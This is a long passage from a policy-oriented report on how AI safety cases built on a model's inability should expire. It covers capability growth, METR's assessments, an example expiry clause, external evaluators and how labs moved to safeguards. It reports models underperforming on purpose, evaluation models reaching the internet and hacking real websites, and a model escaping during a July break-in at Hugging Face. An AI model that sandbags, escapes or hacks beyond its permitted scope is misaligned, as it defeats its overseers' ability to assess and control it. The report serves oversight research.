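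Measurements are also becoming less reliable at the task lengths that matter here. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. A developer whose threshold is 40 hours may therefore be unable to measure m accurately as it nears that threshold.

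### One model or a whole family

All these doubling times describe progress across successive new models, so they are the wrong growth rates for a single model like version 1.0 of M. Version 1.0 can improve only through better prompts, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning or more computation.

METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest these gains are sometimes small. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest benefits beyond 5 million. Two alternative scaffolds appeared to do worse than METR's own. AISI found much larger gains from computation on cyber tasks, so METR's result may not carry over to M. Both organisations compared ways of running a model at roughly one point in time, which doesn't show how fast people will find better ones. M's developer can measure that directly by retesting version 1.0 every month with the newest methods.

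Until the developer has those measurements, it can use the formula in reverse. The claim about version 1.0 has a placeholder window of three months, and the developer wants four more months afterward for retesting and safeguards. With the cautious allowance of 5, version 1.0 is three doublings below the threshold. The window would be too long only if outsiders achieved all three doublings within those seven months, or one every 2.3 months. That is about as fast as the most pessimistic estimate for a whole family, which also benefits from new training, so three months is a cautious window for version 1.0.

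The developer can use the calculation for the family to decide when to prepare for a successor. The shortest answer is two months, so the developer should start work on safeguards two months after releasing version 1.0, even though the claim about version 1.0 lasts for three months.

Neither calculation allows for a sudden jump. If a new model completes tasks eight times as long as the old one could, that is three doublings at once. With a 3-month doubling time, the jump takes 9 months off an 8-month estimate, leaving the developer too little time to add safeguards. A longer record of steady growth wouldn't help, because the formula uses only an average rate. The developer should instead test each new model during training and before any internal use, and treat a much larger training run or a new training method as a separate trigger.

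### METR's forecasts for OpenAI

METR's assessment of GPT-5, published in August 2025, made an inability argument about models that did not exist yet. METR considered two dangers. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers with no AI, or otherwise sets off rapid growth in capability. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets the resources it needs to operate independently of people and avoids being shut down. METR concluded that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to produce either, unless there was a dramatic break in the trend or a risky change in how the models worked or what they could access. GPT-5 completed tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes with a 50% success rate.

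The argument depended partly on information from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The report warns that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

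METR updated the argument in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and gave it a limit of six months. It estimated the new model's 50% length at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected this forward by resampling its data many times, with each sample producing a starting length and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. The projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally before the release. METR used the 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. It thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too low to pose either danger.

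OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Each would make a good expiry condition. For example, if OpenAI discovered a much better way to run the model in January, the argument should have ended then.

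METR also acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation could break the trend. But it specified no measurement that would end the argument early, and nothing in its projection corresponds to r, the time OpenAI would need to respond.

The projection was less extreme than it looked. In February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its published list, and its current estimate for that model is about 12 hours. This doesn't refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI, but a competitor had almost reached the worst case projected for OpenAI two months early. That is a good reason not to base a growth rate on one company's past models. Three months later METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. By then METR could no longer reliably tell whether a model had passed the 20-hour limit its argument relied on.

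METR's later assessments make narrower claims about the future. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR fell back on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that this model would not enable fully automated AI research. Its summary gives no period for which that conclusion should hold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has an "assessment window" of 16 February to 16 March. Readers can see from those dates when the evidence was current, but not when to stop relying on it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now recommends assessing how well developers' alignment and control measures work and how much AI speeds up their research, so missing capabilities are no longer the main focus.

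### Alert thresholds

A developer can also use the time-left formula to decide which test result should start the work on safeguards. Setting t to zero and solving for m gives

alert threshold = θ / (e × 2^(r/d))

With the central values for M's family, the threshold is 6.3 hours. With the cautious values of e = 5 and d = 2 months, it is 2 hours, a twentieth of the danger level. The 2-hour threshold is the better choice for a developer that isn't sure which values are right. It may cause some false alarms, but each one only makes the developer start its safeguards early.

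Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework. *Lessons from External Review* gives no numbers for these thresholds but describes the principle behind them, which comes from the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The gap between the two levels therefore has to cover any growth in capability between tests. If capability doubles every 3 months and the company tests every 6 months, the critical level has to be at least four times the alert threshold, and higher still to allow for elicitation or time to respond.

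An alert threshold is supposed to give warning while the risk is still low, so crossing it doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a warning is useful only if the company acknowledges it and acts.

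### Gaming and unlisted changes

A developer that profits from a model has an incentive to conclude that none of the conditions has been met. It could choose weak scaffolding, test rarely, or dispute definitions once a result is close to the threshold. Cotra, for example, describes the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. People can disagree about the current rate, the earlier rate and the cause.

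In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought, based on METR's evidence, that it already had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

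This may be in good faith, since the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from a threshold of 2. But the example shows why the clause has to say who benefits from the uncertainty. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, a threshold should count as crossed when the upper end of the confidence interval reaches it. METR's interval for the growth in Anthropic's scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a threshold of 2 would count as crossed. This rule gives the developer a reason to measure more precisely, since a narrower interval may keep the argument from expiring.

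Other rules can make gaming harder, though they don't stop a company determined to ignore a result. The developer can write down its scaffolding, token budget and scoring method before testing, keep some practice networks away from the people who train the model, and let outsiders approve any change that relaxes a condition.

The other objection is that the dangerous change may be one nobody listed. No list can be complete, but some conditions don't depend on knowing the cause. A monthly test can detect an improvement whether it comes from a new scaffold or from something nobody has thought of. The developer can strengthen the test by predicting each result and suspending the argument if M does better than the predicted range. METR did something similar with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Before projecting the trend forward, it checked that the model's result lay between the values predicted by a 4-month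 and a 7-month doubling time.

A change that doesn't affect the test results would still not trigger these conditions. For example, M could become useful in a kind of theft that none of the practice networks resemble. The objection is correct about such cases, and the only protection is the expiry date, which limits exposure to three months but doesn't prevent harm during that time. The developer should record this as a residual doubt, and a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe shouldn't accept it without safeguards.

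### A clause for M

The developer can add an expiry clause to its claim about M. Under the cautious values, the argument expires when M completes an 8-hour intrusion in testing, because an attacker with an allowance of 5 might then complete a 40-hour one.

> **Scope.** The inability argument covers version 1.0 of M for three months from release. It expires earlier if any condition below requires it.

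| Observable | Threshold | Who measures it, and when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest practice intrusion completed at least once in 20 attempts | Alert at 2 hours | Head of evaluations, monthly | Work on safeguards starts within a week and finishes within four months |
| The same measurement | 8 hours | Head of evaluations, monthly | The argument expires |
| Ability to underperform on instruction | M can match a weaker model's scores | Head of evaluations, monthly | Failed tests count only after fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
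| Weights | Any change | Release manager, before release | The new version needs its own tests and argument |
| Tools, access and users | Anything outside the tested list, including a fine-tuning service | Product manager, before launch | The launch waits for new tests |
| New elicitation methods | Doubles the task length of a similar model | Red team leader, weekly | The red team tests M with the method within two weeks |
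| Security of the weights | An unexplained copy or login | Head of security, continuously | The argument expires |
| Outside threats | A comparable model commits such a theft, or a new route cuts the job below 40 hours | Head of security, weekly | The developer suspends the argument and recalculates θ |
| Date | Three months after release | Chief safety officer | The argument expires |

> The developer uses the upper end of the confidence interval to decide whether M has crossed a threshold. A theft by an unplanned route counts as a success, and a missed or saturated test counts as a crossed threshold. A result above the predicted range suspends the argument until the developer can explain it. If the argument expires or is suspended, the developer disables M's command line and browser the same day and accepts no new customers. It restores the tools only after an outside reviewer accepts a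 new safety case or, after a suspension, confirms that the argument still holds. If the weights may be on someone else's machine, the developer also tells the authorities. The developer may tighten a condition at any time but needs the outside reviewer's agreement to relax one. Any legal duty to update the safety case applies as well.

If M completed a 3-hour intrusion in the second month, the developer would have to start building safeguards but could keep selling M with its tools switched on. If M completed a 9-hour intrusion, the developer would have to remove its command line and browser that day, although nobody had yet seen M complete the 40-hour intrusion described in the claim.

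## Checking whether an expiry condition has been met

M's expiry clause is of little use if the head of evaluations stops running the monthly test or if nobody acts on the result. Nuclear operators have kept safety cases up to date for decades, and engineers working on self-driving cars have more recently linked individual claims to measurements. AI developers can use both methods, though they have far less time between checks.

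### Reviews and indicators

A nuclear operator normally carries out a periodic safety review every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide to these reviews divides the work into 14 "safety factors", which include ageing, hazard analysis and experience from other plants. The operator checks whether the plant still matches its safety case and how it compares with current standards, which may be stricter than those in force when the plant opened. Operators also have to reassess the safety case whenever they modify the plant, so the ten-year review mainly catches problems that build up unnoticed, such as slow corrosion or the combined effect of many small modifications.

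A ten-year review interval suits equipment that wears out slowly, but with a 3-month doubling time, M's family would go through 40 doublings between reviews. The comparison with current standards is still worth copying, because M could keep failing the practice networks its developer chose at release long after other evaluators had adopted better ones.

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in a safety case, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, recommends using these indicators. For example, a car's safety case might claim that the car misses at most one pedestrian in a million. The manufacturer would track misses on real roads, and if the rate exceeded that limit, the claim would be false even if the car had never hit anyone. An accident rate would reveal the problem later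 and wouldn't identify which claim had failed.

The longest practice intrusion that M completes is an indicator of this kind. The developer can also attach indicators to side-claims, such as the assumption that the tests gave M as much computation as an attacker would. Since M runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can log the tokens used in every customer session and compare the largest figure with the limit in its tests. If a customer runs sessions ten times as long as any test, M's 60 failures are weak evidence about what that customer could do. The developer can update this indicator every day with almost no effort, while an intrusion test takes weeks.

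### Assumptions that failed unnoticed

The British Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case rested on the belief that it was "safe anyway", shows what can happen without such a link. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the fire most likely started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air duct.

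BAE Systems had prepared most of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave considered a missed warning. The ministry's project team rated the risk of a fire from the duct as tolerable, and the fleet was still flying on that basis when XV230 crashed.

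The Nimrod safety case was poor from the start, so it is not a clear example of a sound argument going out of date. But the burst duct was evidence against a particular claim, and nobody withdrew that claim. If a burst duct had automatically suspended the claim, the ministry would have had to justify keeping the aircraft flying.

AI developers have missed failures too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous content, that it had not noticed for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a second failure from Anthropic's report. Models under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents.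 Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

Both failures concerned safeguards, but an inability argument can fail in the same way because it also depends on facts that someone checked once, such as which tools a model can access.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that would keep a safety argument consistent with the facts. It combines two methods from work on autonomous vehicles: safety performance indicators and checkable safety arguments. In a checkable safety argument, software compares the argument with the documents and data it refers to and flags any inconsistency. People still decide how to revise the case.

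Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the idea on the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. The template claims, for example, that the model stays below a threshold on a suite of capture-the-flag exercises. In a dynamic version, that claim could work as follows:

1. The developer links the claim to the latest score and sets the limit at the template's threshold.
2. Each new evaluation updates the score automatically.
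3. If the score crosses the limit, the software marks the claim as false and traces which higher claims depend on it.
4. It alerts the people responsible for the case, who decide whether to repair the argument, add safeguards or take the model offline.

A consistency check would also let the software flag an evaluation report that refers to an older version of the model than the one on sale. This doesn't require running any tests.

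This design works well for routine checks, which people under deadline pressure tend to neglect. But Cârlan and colleagues applied it to a template rather than a commercial model, so they couldn't measure how many real problems it would catch. They also stress that the original argument still has to be correct. If the exercises represent real attacks poorly, the software will still report every day that there are no problems.

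In a 2024 survey of the field, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. Lee and colleagues have since offered a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing, in which the developer argues that each new version is at least as safe as the last. Their pattern requires a timestamp on every piece of evidence and an automatic record linking it to earlier versions. For an inability argument, though, comparing each version only with the last could miss a gradual rise in capability. If ten updates each added 10% to the length of the tasks M completes, each version might pass as roughly equal to the one before, yet the length would grow by a factor of 2.6 overall. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the fixed limit.

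### What the rules require

Three documents show how far these ideas have reached law and policy. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, describes how the company meets both.

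| Document | Does it name a capability change as a trigger? | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | An updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exemptions |
| SB 53 | No, but a substantially modified model needs a new report | A yearly review of the company's framework, and summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
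| OpenAI's framework | Yes, for models subject to the EU AI Act | A decision every six months on whether to update the report, and a yearly assessment of the framework |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring an expiry clause. A company's Model Report has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in capabilities, a new use for the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the earlier tests were unsound. Capabilities can change through further training, new tools or extra computation while the model is running, so the Code also covers gains that don't change the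 weights. The company must finish updating the report before it releases a planned change that triggers an update.

SB 53 leaves more to the company. The company's framework must state any criteria that would trigger an update and how the company decides that it has substantially modified a model, but the law doesn't specify what those criteria should be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims.

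OpenAI's framework follows the Code closely, but its only example of a capability change is one caused by further training. It allows "light touch" evaluations when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has changed. It also lists three cases in which the six-monthly update is unnecessary: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI can rely on the first exemption only if it has measured the model's capabilities recently. The second is harder to defend in an inability argument, because customers may keep using the old model, with better scaffolding, after the new one is released.

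None of the three documents specifies how large a "material" or "substantial" change is. A trigger also leads first to a new assessment, and the model can stay on sale during it. M's clause instead switches off the tools on the day M crosses the limit, before any new assessment. Companies' own policies have also been vague about how much change calls for an update. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends Google's framework for allowing updates to safety cases after release, but asks for more detail on what would require one.

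### When capabilities grow faster than the checks

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. The public therefore learned almost four months late that the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If task lengths double every three months, a developer's newest models could by then handle tasks more than twice as long as the reviewed models could. METR did publish a more current assessment on the same day as its review.

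A check can also be on time and miss the change. Suppose M has just become able to complete an 8-hour intrusion in 5% of its attempts. The chance that a monthly test of 20 attempts detects this is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The developer would therefore miss it about one month in three. With 59 attempts, the chance of detection rises to 95%. If M's abilities were growing as fast as its family's, a month's delay would increase the length of the tasks it completes by 26%, from 8 hours to about 10. An attacker with an allowance of 5 could then manage 50 hours, which exceeds the 40 in the claim. A developer that can run only 20 attempts should lower the limit to about 6.3 hours, which allows for one missed month.

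The usual remedy is to run quick automatic tests often and save the slow ones for when the quick ones show a change. The EU Code calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points that a company can define by time, computation or stage of development. Another remedy is to delay use of the model until it has been tested. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had created a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. That is barely enough time for a typical METR evaluation, but testers no longer have to catch up with a model already in use. The wait does not address gains from scaffolding after it ends.

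### The developer as its own judge

Even after a prompt and accurate test, the developer must decide what the result means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording on AI research is fine, but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He also expects the companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stayed below the threshold. If he is right, the thresholds matter less than the company's judgement, which is the situation an expiry condition is supposed to prevent.

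The main remedy is to let outsiders check. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version, shortly before release, is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders work inside the company and try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims. An inability argument with a numerical limit suits this kind of check because the assessor knows which result would defeat it.

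Anthropic has gone furthest in giving independent evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six work in the company's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto publication. Older agreements were much more restrictive. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, though it redacted nothing.

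Deeper access seems to have changed METR's conclusions about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. An expiry condition for a whole family of models therefore needs to be checked against the unreleased ones too.

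Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction is less of a problem when the question is narrow. Disclosing that "M has completed an 8-hour intrusion" would barely help a competitor, so a developer would have little excuse to redact it, whereas an argument about the pace of research may depend on dozens of commercial secrets.

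OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether they may see anything more. They can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

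Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes reported that by early December Apollo was saying the limits were too narrow for a credible assessment.

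For an inability argument, what these pilots examine matters as much as the access they provide. OpenAI's assessors mainly examine whether models misbehave and whether its monitors would detect it. Apollo comes closest to examining a missing ability when it asks whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. METR's work at Anthropic is a better precedent because it produced evidence about a threshold in the company's own policy. But METR supplied an assessment, and Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been met. M's clause goes further by requiring an outside reviewer to agree before the developer can restore the tools.

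### Withdrawing a model that people pay for

A developer may accept that its argument has expired and still hesitate to act, because customers have built products on the model and it would lose business to competitors. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. OpenAI had little reason to resist, since nobody had called GPT-4o's capabilities dangerous, but the episode shows how quickly users can put pressure on a developer to restore a model.

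Withdrawing a model is easier when the developer can restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days, after users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Rolling back works when a new version of M crosses the limit, but it may not help when a new scaffold makes the existing version dangerous, since the scaffold may work on the previous version too.

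A developer can make it easier to act by preparing a partial withdrawal. M could still write and answer questions without its command line and browser, so many customers would lose little. Contracts can give the developer the right to suspend those tools without notice, which removes one argument for delay. Goemans and colleagues ask for an emergency protocol in their template, and the developer should rehearse it, because a company that has never practiced switching the tools off may be unable to do so quickly in an emergency.

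The stronger remedy is to give someone other than the developer the power to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers took effect only in August 2026. They also depend on the Commission learning that something is wrong, which in turn depends on the developer's reports and the assessors' access.

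### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these consequences is available. The monthly test can still show that the argument has failed, but the developer can only warn people. The inability claim has to hold for as long as anyone might use the weights, against every scaffold and fine-tuning method that people invent in that time.

If outside improvements doubled the task length of version 1.0 every year, a published copy would reach the 40-hour threshold, three doublings away, in three years, and no review could prevent it. The developer therefore needs a much larger margin to publish a model than to host one. Theft creates the same problem even if the developer never chose to publish. In December 2026 EconoTimes carried a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for nation states.

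Because checks after publication come too late, developers have tried attackers' methods on their own models before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. This result is good evidence about the methods of 2025 but weaker evidence about later ones.

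Another approach is to make the inability last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However, the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. The method also suits biology better than M's case, because a developer can leave out papers on pathogens more easily than the ordinary programming skill that an intrusion requires.

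A developer can also delay full release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest version, while it watched for misuse. M's developer could sell access for a year before publishing the weights and measure how quickly outsiders improve what version 1.0 can do. If they doubled its task length twice in that year, only one of the three doublings would be left, and the developer should keep the weights private.

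## What replaces the argument once the capability arrives

If M's inability argument expires, the developer can switch M's command line and browser back on only after an outside reviewer accepts a new safety case. The new case has to rest on safeguards or on how M behaves, not on another inability argument about the same theft. M is fictional, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to replace inability arguments in this way for their strongest models.

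### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, although it hadn't determined that the model had reached the capability threshold for them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy tied levels of protection to such thresholds. Earlier models ran at ASL-2, which combined defences against opportunistic theft of the weights with training to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic designed the next level, ASL-3, to stop more sophisticated attackers, but not states. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that a model needs ASL-3 if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one.

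Anthropic was unsure whether its new Claude model could help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He did not claim to know that the model was risky, and TIME reported that Anthropic could lower the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

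Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections ready on the day of release because it had started early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company decided to implement them when its latest model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them.

Until 2026, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this commitment and the substantial rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Under the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes risk reports and has outsiders review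 them.

In the first of these reports, from February, Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk by considering its models' capabilities and its protective measures together. This mixed case no longer depends on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. That conclusion explicitly depends on the safeguards, so every lapse in them counts against it, including the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

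The company still uses an inability argument for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the 2025 wording, it would have had to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below that threshold, which would have been hard to do when it had admitted in June that the judgement was much less clear than before.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI made its own inability argument in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), writing that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. It expected this to change soon.

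The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

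The company gave up the inability argument in steps:

- On 10 December 2025, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short notice for Bloomberg, reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk.
- In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.
- In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.
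- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said of its unreleased model Astra that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security controls.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would extend its framework.
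- On 28 August it restarted a large training run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The July break-in shows what can happen when a company relies on a model's inability without writing the argument down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A written argument would at least have given someone a claim to test before leaving monitoring off.

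By September, the evidence about Astra was much stronger than "cannot rule out". The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while attempting it. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

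Whether OpenAI kept its rule about halting depends on whether the rule required proof that the model had the capability or only a failure to rule it out. The rule applies once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so on a literal reading the rule never required a halt. If the rule had applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule the capability out, the halt would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI took a middle course, pausing some work and continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

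*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that companies should publish the criteria for adequate safeguards before they decide whether a model is dangerous. This is a fair demand, because a company that sets its standard afterwards can choose one that its existing safeguards already meet.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has changed its rule more clearly than it has changed its reasoning about particular models. In November 2025, it still defended Gemini 3 Pro by pointing to abilities the model lacked. But its 2026 framework takes effect once Google can "no longer rule out" the danger, so the developer has to rule the danger out, as under Anthropic's approach in 2025.

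### Who has to prove what

Reviewers of M could presume that it is incapable until a test proves otherwise, or presume that it is capable until the tests rule that out. These presumptions lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is unclear. M's inability argument expires when M can complete an 8-hour intrusion, and each monthly test gives a range of plausible values for the longest intrusion it can complete.

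| Monthly result | Plausible range | Reviewers presume M incapable | Reviewers presume M capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the limit | 0.5 to 1.5 hours | Argument holds | Argument holds |
| Borderline | 5 to 11 hours | Argument holds | Argument expires |
| Clearly above the limit | 10 to 20 hours | Argument expires | Argument expires |
| Test missed or saturated | Unknown | Argument holds | Argument expires |

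M's clause presumes capability, so a vague result can't keep the argument alive.

The better presumption depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model is capable, c the cost of adding safeguards, and h the harm that they would prevent if it is. On average, the safeguards are worth adding when

p × h > c, or p > c / h

If the harm would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, the developer should add the safeguards once the probability that the model is capable exceeds 1%. Waiting until the developer is 95% sure would make sense only if the safeguards cost 95% as much as the harm.

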